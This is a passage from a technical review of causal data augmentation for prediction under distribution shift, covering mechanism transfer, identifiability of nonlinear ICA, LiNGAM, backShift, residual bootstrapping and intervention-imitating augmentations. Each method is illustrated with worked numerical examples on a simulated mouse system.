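R(ĝ) − R(g\*) ≤ C Σ‖fⱼ − f̂ⱼ‖ + 4Dℜ + 2DB√(log(2/δ)/2n) + smaller terms.

Here, f̂ is the estimate of f, the sum runs over its D components, B is the largest possible loss, and C is a constant that does not depend on n. The quantity ℜ measures how easily predictors of the chosen type can fit random noise.

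The proof splits the excess loss into two parts. One is the difference between the true target distribution and the distribution that f̂ produces, which gives the first term. The norm in this term includes errors in the derivatives of f as well as in its values, because the derivatives determine how densely the artificial records fall in each region. Only a better estimate of f reduces this term, so adding more target cases does not help.

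The other part comes from having a finite sample. Every recovered noise value appears in many artificial records, so a predictor cannot lower its loss much by fitting one unusual combination. This is why ℜ averages over all the noise terms except one. For functions with bounded slopes, Teshima and colleagues show that the standard bound for ordinary training shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2+D)), and theirs in proportion to n^(−1/3). With four variables, a thousandfold increase in target cases divides the standard bound by about 3 and theirs by 10.

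Training on the real target cases alone avoids the first term. The theorem therefore suggests that mechanism transfer is most useful when target cases are few and the estimate of f is good. Because its constants are unknown, the theorem cannot show whether mechanism transfer would do better than training on the target cases alone in a particular problem. It also assumes that f̂ is independent of the target data. Teshima and colleagues' implementation does not strictly meet this condition, since it uses prediction errors on the target cases to decide when to stop training.

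The thesis suggests limiting the damage from a poor estimate of f by training on a weighted average of the losses on real and artificial records. Its experiments do not test different weights.

### Why one environment cannot identify a nonlinear f

Suppose an analyst has unlimited data on X and Y from one environment. Let the first noise term be a mouse's percentile for X among all mice, and let the second be its percentile for Y among mice with the same X. The second percentile is uniformly distributed whatever the value of X, so the two terms are independent. Together they also determine X and Y exactly. The analyst has therefore found an invertible function and independent noise terms that reproduce the data.

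Starting with Y works equally well. The first term is then the percentile for Y among all mice, and the second is the percentile for X among mice with the same Y, so the data fit both X → Y and Y → X. According to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that, without further assumptions, infinitely many solutions produce independent components.

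Many of these solutions come from transformations that change the noise terms but not their joint distribution. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) gives such transformations as a reason for the lack of identifiability. For example, suppose two independent standard Gaussian noise terms are the coordinates of a point in the plane. If the point is rotated around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin, its new coordinates are also independent and standard Gaussian. Undoing the rotation and then applying f is a different function that produces exactly the same data from the new coordinates.

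Choosing the wrong solution can distort the artificial records. If U and V are Gaussian with variance 1, the system Y → X with noise terms Y and X − 0.5Y fits the source data exactly as well as the true system. But recombining those terms for the three target mice gives a regression of Y on X with a slope of 0.37 instead of 1.

### How several environments identify f

A second environment can rule out the reversed system only if it changes the noise terms U and V in different ways. If the variances of U and V both double, the slope of X on Y stays at 0.5, and the reversed system still fits. If only the variance of U doubles, the slope becomes 0.67, so no reversed linear system with fixed coefficients fits both environments.

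For nonlinear systems, generalised contrastive learning has a sufficient condition for identifying f. At any set of values for the D noise terms, the first and second derivatives of each term's log density form a list of 2D numbers for each environment. When the list for one reference environment is subtracted from all the others, 2D of the resulting lists must be linearly independent.

This requires at least 2D + 1 source environments, which is seven for three variables and 41 for twenty. With Gaussian noise, the condition fails if the environments change only the means or only the variances, however many there are. Teshima and colleagues say that the condition is intrinsically difficult to check from data, but they note that it is not known to be necessary and expect later work to weaken it.

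Even when the condition holds, the method identifies each noise term only up to an invertible transformation (it might recover V³ instead of V, for example), and it doesn't show which noise term belongs to which variable. Neither limitation affects mechanism transfer, because the third step reverses whatever transformation the second step applied. The analyst therefore doesn't need the causal graph or the separate structural equations.

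### When invertibility fails

The noise terms must also be recoverable from each record. They cannot be recovered if the outcome is a yes-or-no diagnosis, since patients with different noise values can have the same diagnosis. Measurement error causes a similar problem because it adds a second noise term to a variable, and the two terms cannot both be recovered from a single measured value.

Teshima's thesis tests how much this matters in simulations with twenty variables, 42 source environments of 512 records each, and 30 target cases. The simulated f first compresses the twenty noise terms into fewer dimensions, so it cannot be inverted exactly. With five or more dimensions, mechanism transfer still improved on a predictor trained only on the target cases, but with fewer it more often made predictions worse. This is encouraging evidence only about invertibility, because the simulated noise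 terms were independent and all the environments had the same f.

### Fewer environments when the noise is Gaussian

Montagna (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle*, proves that three environments can identify the causal graph of a nonlinear system with any number of variables. The system must have no cycles or hidden confounders, and its noise terms must be Gaussian. Two of the environments must rescale the noise terms of the third by factors that differ sufficiently from one term to another.

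The proof uses the curvature of the logarithm of the data's density at the point where every noise term equals its mean. The difference in this curvature between two environments has the form JᵀΩJ, where J contains the derivatives of the inverse of f at that point and Ω is a diagonal matrix whose entries measure how much each noise term's distribution changed. Comparing each of the two rescaled environments with the third gives two such matrices, with the same J but different Ω. Together they determine J, apart from the order and scale of its rows, as long as no two noise terms changed in the same proportions. The zeros in J then show which variables have no direct effect on which others.

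In simulations with two variables and three environments of 2,000 records each, Montagna's algorithm nearly always found the right causal direction. It also recovered the causal order in linear systems with up to 50 variables, but it did poorly on larger nonlinear systems, which were tested with at most five variables.

Mechanism transfer requires knowing f everywhere, but this theorem gives its derivatives at only one point. However, knowing the graph removes the main ambiguity in the percentile construction. Suppose the analyst knows that X causes Y and that there is no hidden confounder. If f is smooth and invertible, Y must always rise or always fall as V increases. A mouse's percentile for Y among mice with the same X is therefore V on a different scale. Three environments are thus also enough in principle to identify f when the noise is Gaussian, although estimating these percentiles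 for every combination of causes would take a lot of data.

Other research restricts f instead of adding environments. One proposal, *independent mechanism analysis*, requires the effects of different noise terms on the variables to be orthogonal. According to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), this excludes the percentile solutions, but nobody has shown that it identifies f completely. The requirement also fits structural equations poorly. In the mouse example, increasing U by one unit raises X and Y by one each, while increasing V by one unit raises only Y. These effects, (1, 1) and (0, 1), are not orthogonal. In a two-variable system, the effects of the noise terms can be orthogonal only if X has no effect on Y.

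### Linear equations with non-Gaussian noise

If the equations are linear and the noise is not Gaussian, data from one environment are enough. Shimizu and colleagues introduced this approach in 2006 as LiNGAM, short for "linear non-Gaussian acyclic model". Suppose U and V are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, X = U and Y = X + V. Regressing Y on X leaves the residual V, which is independent of X. Regressing X on Y leaves the residual X − 0.5Y, which is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, but 1 or −1 when Y is 0. This residual is uncorrelated with Y but depends on it, so the direction must be X → Y.

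With Gaussian noise, each residual would be independent of its predictor, and the test could not tell the directions apart. Ni explains this with the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. Two weighted sums of the same independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. Here, Y and X − 0.5Y both contain U and V.

LiNGAM extends this idea to any number of variables. It uses linear independent component analysis to estimate the reduced-form coefficients, up to the order and scale of the noise terms. It then recovers the structural equations by assuming that the graph has no cycles and using the convention that each noise term has coefficient 1 in its own equation. A later version, DirectLiNGAM, uses regressions like those in the example. It finds a variable that is independent of the residuals when the others are regressed on it, removes its contribution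 from the others, and repeats.

Mechanism transfer can use linear independent component analysis alone, since the order and scale of the noise terms do not matter. Teshima and colleagues note that both of their theorems still hold. The linear method needs only one source environment instead of 2D + 1, but at most one noise term may be Gaussian. If the noise is close to Gaussian, a finite sample may give little information about the direction. Hidden common causes and measurement error add noise terms that the basic model does not allow for.

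Other methods also work with a single environment. Ni describes results for equations of the form Y = g(X) + V, in which a nonlinear g can reveal the causal direction even with Gaussian noise. The analyst can then recover V by subtracting g(X) from Y. Linear systems with Gaussian noise are also identifiable if all the noise terms have the same variance, but changing a variable's units, such as from grams to milligrams, would break this assumption without changing any causal relationship.

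### backShift and unknown shift interventions

Rothenhäusler and others introduced the backShift method in 2015. It also assumes linear equations but allows Gaussian noise, hidden confounders and feedback loops. It uses environments in which unknown interventions add random amounts to the variables. These amounts must be independent of the original noise and of one another, and the original noise must have the same covariances in every environment. Montagna considers backShift the closest earlier work to his own theorem, apart from its restriction to linear models.

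The method compares covariances across environments. Suppose again that Y = X + V, but a hidden confounder gives U and V, each with variance 1, a covariance of 0.5. The table shows one environment without shifts and two with shifts of different variances.

| Environment | Variance of X | Covariance of X and Y | Variance of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shifts | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Shifts with variance 2 on X and 1 on Y | 3.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
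| Shifts with variance 1 on X and 3 on Y | 2.0 | 2.5 | 7.0 |

An ordinary regression in the first environment gives a slope of 1.5, which includes the effect of the confounder. Subtracting the first row from the others removes everything that stayed the same, including the confounder's contribution. If X causes Y, the change in the covariance divided by the change in the variance of X should be the same for both shifted environments. The ratios are 2/2 and 1/1, so the coefficient is 1. If Y caused X, dividing by the change in the variance of Y would have to give equal ratios, but it gives 2/3 and 1/4.

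With more variables, backShift looks for a single set of coefficients that explains all the changes in covariance. Three environments can be enough for any number of variables, provided that no two variables receive shifts in the same proportions across environments. Montagna's requirement is similar.

If there are no hidden confounders, mechanism transfer could use the equations that backShift finds. With a hidden confounder, even perfectly estimated equations are not enough, because the second step treats dependent noise terms as independent. Suppose the target has the covariances in the first row of the table. The best prediction of Y from X has a slope of 1.5 and an error of 0.75. Recombining U and V breaks their correlation, so the artificial records have a slope of 1, and a predictor trained on them has an error of 1. With enough target cases, a regression on the real records alone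 would predict better.

### Discarding artificial records outside the source data

Recombination can also produce records unlike any in the sources, where a neural network's estimate of f may be badly wrong. Teshima and colleagues therefore filter the artificial records with a *one-class support vector machine*, which learns a boundary around a set of points. They train it on the pooled source data and set it to leave at most about a tenth of the source records outside. They discard every artificial record outside the boundary and add the original target cases afterward, so that the filter cannot remove them.

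The filtering step, which neither theorem covers, reduces the error from extrapolating f but can introduce a different error. Suppose no source mouse has a Y above 6, so the filter discards the artificial mouse with X = 4 and Y = 7. The regression on the eight remaining records has a slope of 0.66 instead of 1. The discarded record combined a high U with a high V, so the two noise terms are no longer independent in the remaining records.

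The problem is likely to be worst when the target differs greatly from the sources, because the filter then discards more of the artificial records. An analyst can count the discarded records and use held-out target cases to compare predictors trained with and without the filter. This comparison would be very noisy with only a handful of labelled cases.

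## Other ways to augment data with causal knowledge

Mechanism transfer needs several source environments and a few labelled target cases. Other forms of causal data augmentation can start from a single dataset if the analyst has a causal graph, fitted structural equations or a transformation that leaves the outcome unchanged. Some of these methods reduce variance, so that predictions depend less on which cases are in a small sample. Others help the predictor handle a target environment with a different distribution. Both benefits can lower the error on new cases, so they are easy to confuse.

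They differ in what they would do with unlimited source data. For the mice with X → Y → Z and noise variances of 1, 1 and 0.25, an ordinary regression on unlimited data from untreated mice gives 0.2X + 0.8Z, and its error rises from 0.20 to 5.96 if a drug adds 3 to Z. Predicting well under the drug requires a different formula, but a method that only reduces variance gets close to the same one with fewer mice, so it can't reduce the 5.96 by much.

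### Recombining values using only the graph

The graph for the mice implies that X and Z are independent given Y. If the laboratory recorded Y only as high or low, an analyst could sort the mice into two groups by Y and pair every X with every Z in the same group. Ten mice, with five in each group, would give 50 records.

Teshima and Sugiyama extended this idea to general graphs in 2021. Their method builds each artificial record one variable at a time, causes first, and copies each value from a real record. For the mice, it takes X from mouse i, Y from mouse j and Z from mouse k, and gives the result the weight

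w = (1/n) × K(Xᵢ − Xⱼ)/Σₘ K(Xᵢ − Xₘ) × K(Yⱼ − Yₖ)/Σₘ K(Yⱼ − Yₘ).

The *kernel* K is largest when the difference inside the brackets is zero, so Y comes mostly from mice whose X was close to the chosen X, and Z from mice whose Y was close to the chosen Y. The weight has no term comparing Xᵢ with Xₖ because the graph has no arrow from X to Z. The analyst trains an ordinary predictor on all the weighted records.

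The results depend on the kernel's width. If the kernel is very narrow, each value matches only its own record, and the artificial data are copies of the originals. If it is too wide, the relation between X and Y weakens. With a Gaussian kernel of standard deviation h and many mice, the slope of Y on X in the artificial records is 1/(1 + h²) instead of 1. A common rule of thumb sets h at about 0.54 for 30 mice and 0.34 for 300, which would reduce the slope to roughly 0.78 and 0.90.

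Poinsot and Leite (2023), in *A Guide for Practical Use of ADMG Causal Data Augmentation*, tested the method on simulated data, with boosted decision trees as the predictor and the correct graph supplied. The method needed at least 300 records to improve on training with the original data. Outliers worsened the results because they distorted the weights and spread into the artificial records.

To save computation, the method drops a record as soon as its weight falls below a threshold. Poinsot and Leite found that only a narrow range of thresholds helped. The weight has one factor per variable, so the same threshold is stricter in larger systems. At a threshold of 0.001, a record whose factors are all equal is kept if each factor is at least 0.37 with seven variables, or at least 0.76 with 25. But larger graphs also imply more independences, and the method's advantage grew with the number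 of variables. Poinsot and Leite recommend the method for refining the estimate of a distribution, not as a remedy for a shortage of data.

The original experiments had better results. On two datasets with graphs drawn by experts, the average error fell by 3% to 7% when training samples were small. With graphs estimated from the data, most improvements were small. In these experiments, real records had half the total weight, whereas Poinsot and Leite trained on the weighted artificial set alone. This may explain part of the difference.

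This kind of recombination reduces variance within one distribution. It uses only conditional independences, which are the same for the chain X → Y → Z and the fork X ← Y → Z, so the artificial records contain no information about what an intervention would do.

*Causal bootstrapping* (Little and Badawy, 2019) also starts from a graph, but it resamples observational records to resemble data from an experiment. This is possible when the observational data and the graph determine the experimental distribution. Suppose hospitals A and B contribute equal numbers of scans, and 80% of the patients at A and 20% at B have a disease. If each hospital's scanner leaves its own marks on the images, a classifier can lower its error by recognising the scanner. Giving the healthy patients at A and the sick patients at B four times the weight of the others makes the disease equally common at both hospitals,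 so the marks no longer predict it. The reweighting changes what the classifier would learn even from unlimited data.

The weights in this example require a record of which hospital each scan came from. *Mechanism Learning* (2024) uses another formula, the *front-door* adjustment, which allows unmeasured confounders but requires a measured variable through which the whole effect of the cause passes.

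### Fitting the equations and resampling the residuals

*Causal-residual bootstrapping*, the method of Gajewski and colleagues, replaces the kernel with regressions. It assumes that each variable is a function of its direct causes plus independent noise. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the variables so that causes come before their effects.
2. Regress each variable on its direct causes and store the residuals. For a variable without causes, store the observed values.
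3. To generate a record, draw a stored value for each variable without causes. Then calculate the others in order, each from the generated values of its causes plus a randomly drawn residual.

Mechanism transfer also recombines noise, but it learns its equations from other environments, whereas here they come from the same small dataset. In the earlier example, the regression of Y on X for the three target mice was 3 + 0.14X, and records generated from that equation would only reproduce the same line. The useful information comes from the missing arrows, so a linear version of the method gains nothing when every pair of variables has an arrow between them.

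For linear equations with Gaussian noise and a correct graph, Gajewski and colleagues prove that, in large samples,

expected error without the graph − expected error with the graph = C/N,

where N is the number of training cases and C depends on the graph and the distribution. Each missing arrow fixes a coefficient at zero. The data then have fewer coefficients to determine, and the estimates of the rest vary less. For predicting Y from X and Z in the mice, the missing arrow is the one from X to Z, and C works out at about 0.12. With 30 mice, the graph lowers the expected error from about 0.213 to 0.209. With 300 mice, the gain is a tenth as large. Missing arrows contribute only if they involve the outcome or its Markov blanket.

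Gajewski and colleagues say that the improvement holds for any test distribution, but their proof covers only covariate shift, where the distribution of the predictors changes and the outcome's regression coefficients stay fixed. It does not cover the drug that acts on Z. With unlimited data from untreated mice, their method also gives 0.2X + 0.8Z.

They tested the method on Gamella and colleagues' light tunnel, whose physics determines the graph. Using 100 training cases, they predicted each of twenty variables from the others with boosted decision trees. The mean squared error, averaged over the variables, was 0.38 with augmentation and 0.42 without. The largest gain was for the lamp's green setting, where the error fell from 0.41 to 0.18. The kernel method of Teshima and Sugiyama did no better than training without augmentation at any sample size.

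Nearly half of the total gain, however, came from six variables with errors above 1 both with and without augmentation. If the variables are standardised, as they seem to be from these values, always predicting the average would do about as well. The artificial records probably just stopped the trees from fitting chance patterns, which reduces variance but does not make these variables predictable. The advantage over no augmentation also shrank as the sample grew, as expected from the C/N law.

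In a second set of tests, the method used a graph that DirectLiNGAM learned from the data. The table gives the average errors with 100 training cases, along with those of a diffusion model, which is a neural network that generates artificial records without a causal graph.

| Dataset | Original data | Causal-residual bootstrapping | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light tunnel | 0.422 | 0.383 | 0.483 |
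| White wine | 0.679 | 0.689 | 0.757 |
| Red wine | 0.587 | 0.635 | 0.586 |
| Boston housing | 0.364 | 0.457 | 0.371 |
| Protein signalling | 0.998 | 0.766 | 0.545 |

In these tests, Gajewski and colleagues trained on the artificial records alone, so the results measure how well these records replace real ones, not how much they add to them. Causal-residual bootstrapping did not help on the wine or housing data. On the protein data, records from every generator worked better than the original records, even when the generator used no causal information, so the improvement is weak evidence for the value of the graph. The method clearly succeeded only on the light tunnel data, the dataset whose construction best fits its assumptions.

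Gajewski and colleagues' artificial records preserve causal direction better than those of the kernel method. In simulations with linear equations and non-Gaussian noise, DirectLiNGAM became worse at orienting the arrows when the kernel method's records were added, but not when theirs were. This is useful for sharing synthetic data that others can analyse causally, but it does not by itself improve prediction.

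Bühler, Purucker and Hutter (2026), in *Causal Data Augmentation for Robust Fine-Tuning of Tabular Foundation Models*, apply a similar idea to a *tabular foundation model*, a neural network trained in advance on many tables to make predictions for new ones. They estimate graphs from at most 600 training records, fit the equations, and fine-tune the network on equal parts of real and artificial data. They measure accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

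Across 33 datasets, the median gain over the original network was 0.12% with augmentation and 0.10% with ordinary fine-tuning. These are relative changes, so a score of 0.85000 would rise to 0.85102 with augmentation and 0.85085 with ordinary fine-tuning. The standard deviations across datasets were much larger (0.63 and 0.98). Fine-tuning on artificial records alone made the median result worse than no fine-tuning. Augmentation more noticeably reduced the median gap between validation and test performance, from 0.67% to 0.30%, which makes the validation cases a better guide to when to stop training. The training and test cases came from random splits of the same datasets, so the experiment did not test robustness to a change of environment.

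### What a missing arrow costs when the graph is wrong

Suppose X also raises Z directly, so that Z = X + Y + W, but the analyst's graph omits this arrow. Causal-residual bootstrapping then regresses Z on Y alone, which gives a slope of 1.5, and draws the residuals independently of X. The artificial records have the right variance for every variable and the right covariances of Y with X and Z. Only the covariance between X and Z is wrong. It is 1.5, the value that makes X and Z independent given Y, instead of 2.

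A regression trained on these records gives 0.25X + 0.5Z, with an error of 0.375 on real mice. The correct formula, −0.6X + 0.8Z, has an error of 0.20. The false independence therefore adds 0.175 to the error, about 45 times the improvement from the correct graph in the earlier example with 30 mice, and collecting more data does not reduce this added error. Giving the real records half the weight lowers the error to 0.286. The kernel method would have the same problem, because its choice of Z also doesn't depend on X.

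An unnecessary arrow does much less harm than a missing one. If the analyst adds an arrow from X to Z when X does not affect Z, the method only loses the small gain it could have had without the arrow. An analyst who is unsure about an arrow should therefore usually include it, although each added arrow reduces how much the augmentation can help.

### Transformations that imitate an intervention

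An analyst can change the regression formula by transforming the data, without a full graph or fitted equations. Suppose the analyst adds random noise with variance 9 to Z in the training records and leaves X and Y unchanged. This imitates an experiment that disturbs Z, and the regression becomes 0.90X + 0.10Z. When the drug adds 3 to Z, the new formula's error is 0.90 instead of 5.96, but in untreated mice its error is 0.82 instead of 0.20.

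Adding the same noise to X would be a mistake, because a real change in X also changes Y. The altered records pair new values of X with old values of Y, so a predictor trained on them would treat Y as hardly depending on X. A regression of Y on X alone would have a slope of 0.1, and its error on untreated mice would rise from 1.00 to 1.81.

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, give the general condition for images. They assume that the environment causes some features of an image, E, and the outcome causes others, F. The image is f(E, F). A transformation imitates an intervention on E if

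transform(f(E, F)) = f(changed E, F).

For example, most cows in a training set may appear in green pastures and most camels in deserts. Randomly changing the colours imitates photographing the animals against backgrounds of other colours, provided the change does not remove anything that identifies the animal.

Their selection procedure tries each transformation on a list and trains a classifier to predict the environment from the transformed images. It keeps the transformation that makes this classifier least accurate, along with any that do about equally well. On handwritten digits that appeared at a different angle in each environment, it selected random rotations. Average accuracy in classifying digits at an angle missing from the training data rose from 85.7% to 95.9%.

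A harder test used digits whose colour predicted the label in training but usually pointed to the wrong label in the target. Colour is an effect of the label, like Z in the mouse example, and the label affects it differently in the target. The procedure selected changes of hue and position, and accuracy rose from 17.1% to 74.1%. The experimenters had flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can reach about 75%. Invariant risk minimisation reached 66.9%, even with settings tuned on the test data.

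The results were more mixed on a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Random colour changes raised the average accuracy from 67.1% to 74.9%, compared with 73.4% for the best competing method. Much of this gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 54.1% to 72.2%. Several competing methods did better on photographs.

The selection procedure can choose badly because it measures only how well a transformation hides the environment. Blanking the whole image would hide the environment perfectly, but it would also remove all information about the outcome. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst usually cannot verify which features a transformation affects. When they applied all ten transformations on their list together, accuracy fell to 70.5% on the rotated digits and 58.8% on the four styles of picture, which was worse than using no augmentation. Random rotation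 alone also lowered accuracy on the pictures. Even a transformation that preserves the label can remove useful information. Rotating a picture of an elephant, for example, does not change its label but removes the upright posture that helps a classifier recognise it.

### Using a symmetry to reduce hidden confounding

*An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) studies transformations that leave the causal function's output unchanged, so that f(transformed x) = f(x). It examines whether such a *symmetry* can reduce the error from a hidden confounder. Reducing variance cannot remove this error, because it remains even with unlimited data.

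Suppose X₁ = H + U₁, X₂ = H + U₂ and Y = X₁ + H + V, where H is hidden and the noise terms H, U₁, U₂ and V each have variance 1. X₂ has no effect on Y, but it helps predict H, so an ordinary regression predicts Y as 1.33X₁ + 0.33X₂. Augmenting the data by adding a lot of noise to X₂ respects the symmetry and makes X₂ useless for predicting H, so the regression becomes 1.5X₁. Now suppose an experimenter sets X₁ and X₂ without regard to H but keeps their usual joint distribution. The augmentation lowers the mean squared error in that experiment from 2.67 to 2.50, while the true causal function, X₁, would have an error of 2.00.

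Akbar and colleagues prove that, in a linear Gaussian model, a transformation of this kind never increases the error under such an intervention. It reduces the error exactly when it disturbs the predictors in a direction that the confounding affects. The analyst still has to know the symmetry, and the theorem does not guarantee a better estimate of each coefficient. In the example, the coefficient of X₁ moves further from its true value of 1. The theorem also does not guarantee better predictions in the original environment. In the example, the error there rises from 1.33 to 1.50 because the information about H was useful in that environment.

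They also propose a stronger version that uses the random amount of transformation as an additional variable. With squared error, this version is anchor regression with the transformation as the anchor and γ = 1 + 1/α, where α is the weight on the ordinary regression loss, so it protects against transformations somewhat larger than those in the augmented data.

Akbar and colleagues kept the augmented dataset the same size as the original, so that the gains could not come from having more records. In simulations, augmentation brought the estimate closer to the causal function, and the stronger version usually brought it closer still. The same happened with measurements from an optical device in which a hidden variable controlled two lights, one affecting the recorded image and the other the sensor reading. In that test, they augmented the data by adding small random noise to the pixels. Because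 the true function depends on the pixel values, this is only approximately a symmetry, and the theorem does not strictly cover the result.

### Rescaling the differences between groups

*Anchor data augmentation* uses the rescaling step of anchor regression to create training records. This step changes the group averages but not the deviations within groups. In the earlier example, drugs raised Z by 1 in one group of mice and lowered it by 1 in the other. With γ = 5, the artificial records resemble those of mice whose drugs raised or lowered Z by √5 (about 2.24). Like anchor regression, this prepares the predictor for distribution shifts, but only in the directions in which the groups already differ.

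An analyst can combine records for several values of γ. If a third of them use γ = 1, a third γ = 5 and a third γ = 9, ordinary least squares gives 0.84X + 0.16Z, the same predictor as anchor regression with γ = 5. For a linear predictor, the artificial records therefore add nothing to anchor regression, but the analyst can also use them to train a neural network or a set of decision trees.

The transformation can produce false records when the relation is curved. Suppose Y = X², and one group contains the records (1, 1) and (3, 9). Doubling the group averages while keeping the deviations gives (3, 6) and (5, 14), but the correct values of Y are 9 and 25. Dividing the new records by two gives (1.5, 3) and (2.5, 7). These are much closer to the correct values of 2.25 and 6.25 because each lies between an original record and the group's average. The remaining error is small if the relation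 is nearly straight within each group.

The groups must also reflect real differences between environments. If a clustering algorithm forms them from a single dataset, the differences between their averages need not resemble any intervention. The artificial records may still smooth the predictor and reduce its variance, but there is no reason to expect them to resemble the changes in a new environment.

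## The two approaches compared on one system

In an appendix, Teshima and colleagues compare mechanism transfer with the separating-set method of Magliacane and colleagues and argue that neither problem setting contains the other. The separating-set method allows interventions that replace a structural equation, whereas mechanism transfer requires every equation to stay the same. But mechanism transfer lets every noise distribution change, including that of the outcome Y, so its causal graph has an arrow from the source/target indicator C1 to every variable. The separating-set method excludes the arrow from C1 to Y.

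The argument is correct, but the two settings overlap. An intervention that only changes the noise distributions of some predictors leaves all the equations intact and has no direct effect on the outcome. Both methods allow such an intervention, as long as there are no hidden confounders. Three interventions on the mice show what happens in the overlap and in the cases that only one method allows.

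### Three target environments

The system is again X1 = U, Y = X1 + V and X3 = Y + W, where the noise terms have variances 1, 1 and 0.1. The source mice are untreated. The target is one of the following:

- **Case A:** a drug adds 2 to X1 and 3 to X3. Both settings include this case.
- **Case B:** an experimenter disconnects X3 from Y and sets it at random, with mean 0 and variance 0.1. Only the separating-set method allows this.
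- **Case C:** a drug adds 2 directly to Y. Only mechanism transfer allows this.

The table compares the source regression on the separating set {X1}, the source regression on X1 and X3, and mechanism transfer. It assumes the analyst knows the reduced form f of the source system exactly and has unlimited data, so all the avoidable error comes from false assumptions or discarded information. The last column gives the error of the best linear prediction from X1 and X3 for each target.

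| Target | {X1} | X1 and X3 | Mechanism transfer | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: X1 and X3 shifted | 1.00 | 7.53 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B: X3's equation replaced | 1.00 | 1.91 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| C: Y shifted | 5.00 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

In case A, the two source regressions have the errors calculated earlier for this drug. An additive shift changes only the noise distributions, so f is still correct. Mechanism transfer recovers noise terms that average 2, 0 and 3 and are still independent, and recombining them reproduces the target distribution. The regression on the artificial records is 0.09X1 + 0.91X3 − 2.73, which has the same slopes as the source regression but a different intercept. Its error is 1/11, about 0.09.

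In case B, X1 predicts Y as well as before, with an error of 1.00, but X3 is now pure noise. The source regression still gives X3 a weight of 0.91, so its error is 0.91X1 + V − 0.91X3, which has variance 0.83 + 1 + 0.08 = 1.91.

Mechanism transfer fails in case B because it still applies the old equation for X3. It calculates W as X3 − Y, which is now X3 − X1 − V. The calculated W has a variance of 2.1 instead of 0.1, and a correlation of −0.69 with both U and V. Recombination removes these correlations, and f then adds Y back, so X3 in the artificial records equals Y plus independent noise of variance 2.1 and appears to carry information about Y. The resulting regression is 0.68X1 + 0.32X3. Its error is 0.10 + 1 + 0.01 = 1.11 on real target mice but only 0.68 on the artificial records, so an analyst who evaluated it on those records would think it much more accurate than it is.

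The damage to mechanism transfer is small in this example. Its error never exceeds 1.125, whatever mean and variance the experimenter gives X3, because a more variable X3 receives less weight. The error of the source regression on both variables can grow without limit. Replacing the equation for Y can harm mechanism transfer more. If X1 were the only predictor and the equation became Y = −X1 + V, mechanism transfer would still produce records with a slope of 1, and its error would be 5, while a regression on enough real target cases would have an error of 1.

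In case C, the shift in Y does not appear in X1, so the regression on {X1} predicts 2 too low and its error is 1 + 2² = 5. X3 also rises by 2, so the prediction from the regression on both variables rises by 0.91 × 2 = 1.82, which leaves a bias of 0.18 and an error of 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.12. The drug changes only the average of V, so the f used in mechanism transfer remains correct and the error is 0.09.

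The separating-set method would give no warning in case C. The unlabelled target data show that X3 is 2 higher among mice with the same X1, which the method would attribute to a direct effect of the drug on X3. If the source data have the three independence properties described earlier, the solver can still prove that {X1} is a separating set, and the method's predictions would be off by 5.

Case B is also harder for the separating-set method than the table shows. Magliacane and colleagues tested independence with partial correlations, which can detect a change in the average of X3 but not a change in its variance alone. The average is 0 in both environments, so their test would miss C1's effect on X3. The solver could then accept {X1, X3}, with an error of 1.91. A test that compares whole distributions would avoid this mistake.

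### How much of the advantage comes from target outcomes

Mechanism transfer uses labelled target mice, while the two source regressions in the table use none. This accounts for most of its advantage in cases A and C. In both cases, the source regression on X1 and X3 has the right slopes but the wrong intercept. An analyst with a few labelled target mice could correct the intercept by subtracting the average prediction error.

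With n labelled mice, the expected error of this corrected regression is 0.091 × (1 + 1/n). With five mice and Gaussian noise, it is 0.11 in both case A and case C. The expected error would be about 0.13 for mechanism transfer with a known f, and 0.33 for a regression on the five target mice alone. Knowing f therefore helps compared with using only the target mice, but a simple correction to the source regression does slightly better, because mechanism transfer re-estimates the variances of the noise terms from five mice even though those variances have not changed.

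Mechanism transfer has an advantage when the slopes need to change. Suppose the drug only makes X3 noisier, raising the variance of W from 0.1 to 4. The source regression's average prediction error is already zero, so correcting the intercept does not help, and the mean squared error is 3.31. Using X1 alone gives 1.00. With enough labelled target cases, mechanism transfer estimates the higher variance, reduces the weight on X3, and reaches 0.80.

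In general, target cases are needed only to estimate what has changed. Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, prove this for linear systems in which the outcome causes the predictors. In the worst case, any method that uses only target data has an excess error at least of order d/n, for d predictors and n labelled cases, even with unlimited unlabelled data. If the change between source and target has only r dimensions, and there are plentiful source data for estimating the rest of the system, the rate can fall to r/n. With 100 predictors and a two-dimensional change, the labelled cases are needed to estimate two quantities instead of 100.

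Ha and Chen obtain such rates for three kinds of change: additive disturbances in a few directions, changes in a few of the relations among the predictors, and low-dimensional changes in how the outcome affects the predictors. Each requires a different starting model and a different restriction on how that model may change in the target cases. If the analyst doesn't know which kind of change has occurred, Ha and Chen propose making all the corrections and choosing among the resulting candidates with a small labelled validation set. The number of additional labelled cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

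Labels would also help a method based on invariant sets. If an analyst used them only to choose between the two source regressions in the first table, the errors would be 1.00, 1.00 and 0.12 in the three cases. The candidates' errors differ by at least 0.9 in every case, so the choice should not require many mice. Kostin and colleagues point out that picking the candidate with the lowest error in a small target sample can require differences of the order of 1/√n, much more than their own procedure needs.

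### When the outcome causes every predictor

If Y causes every predictor and the environment acts only on the predictors, the empty set is a separating set, as in the earlier fork X1 ← Y → X3. Teshima and colleagues overlook the empty set when they also argue that there may be no separating set if Y causes every predictor, because conditioning on any predictor makes C1 and Y dependent.

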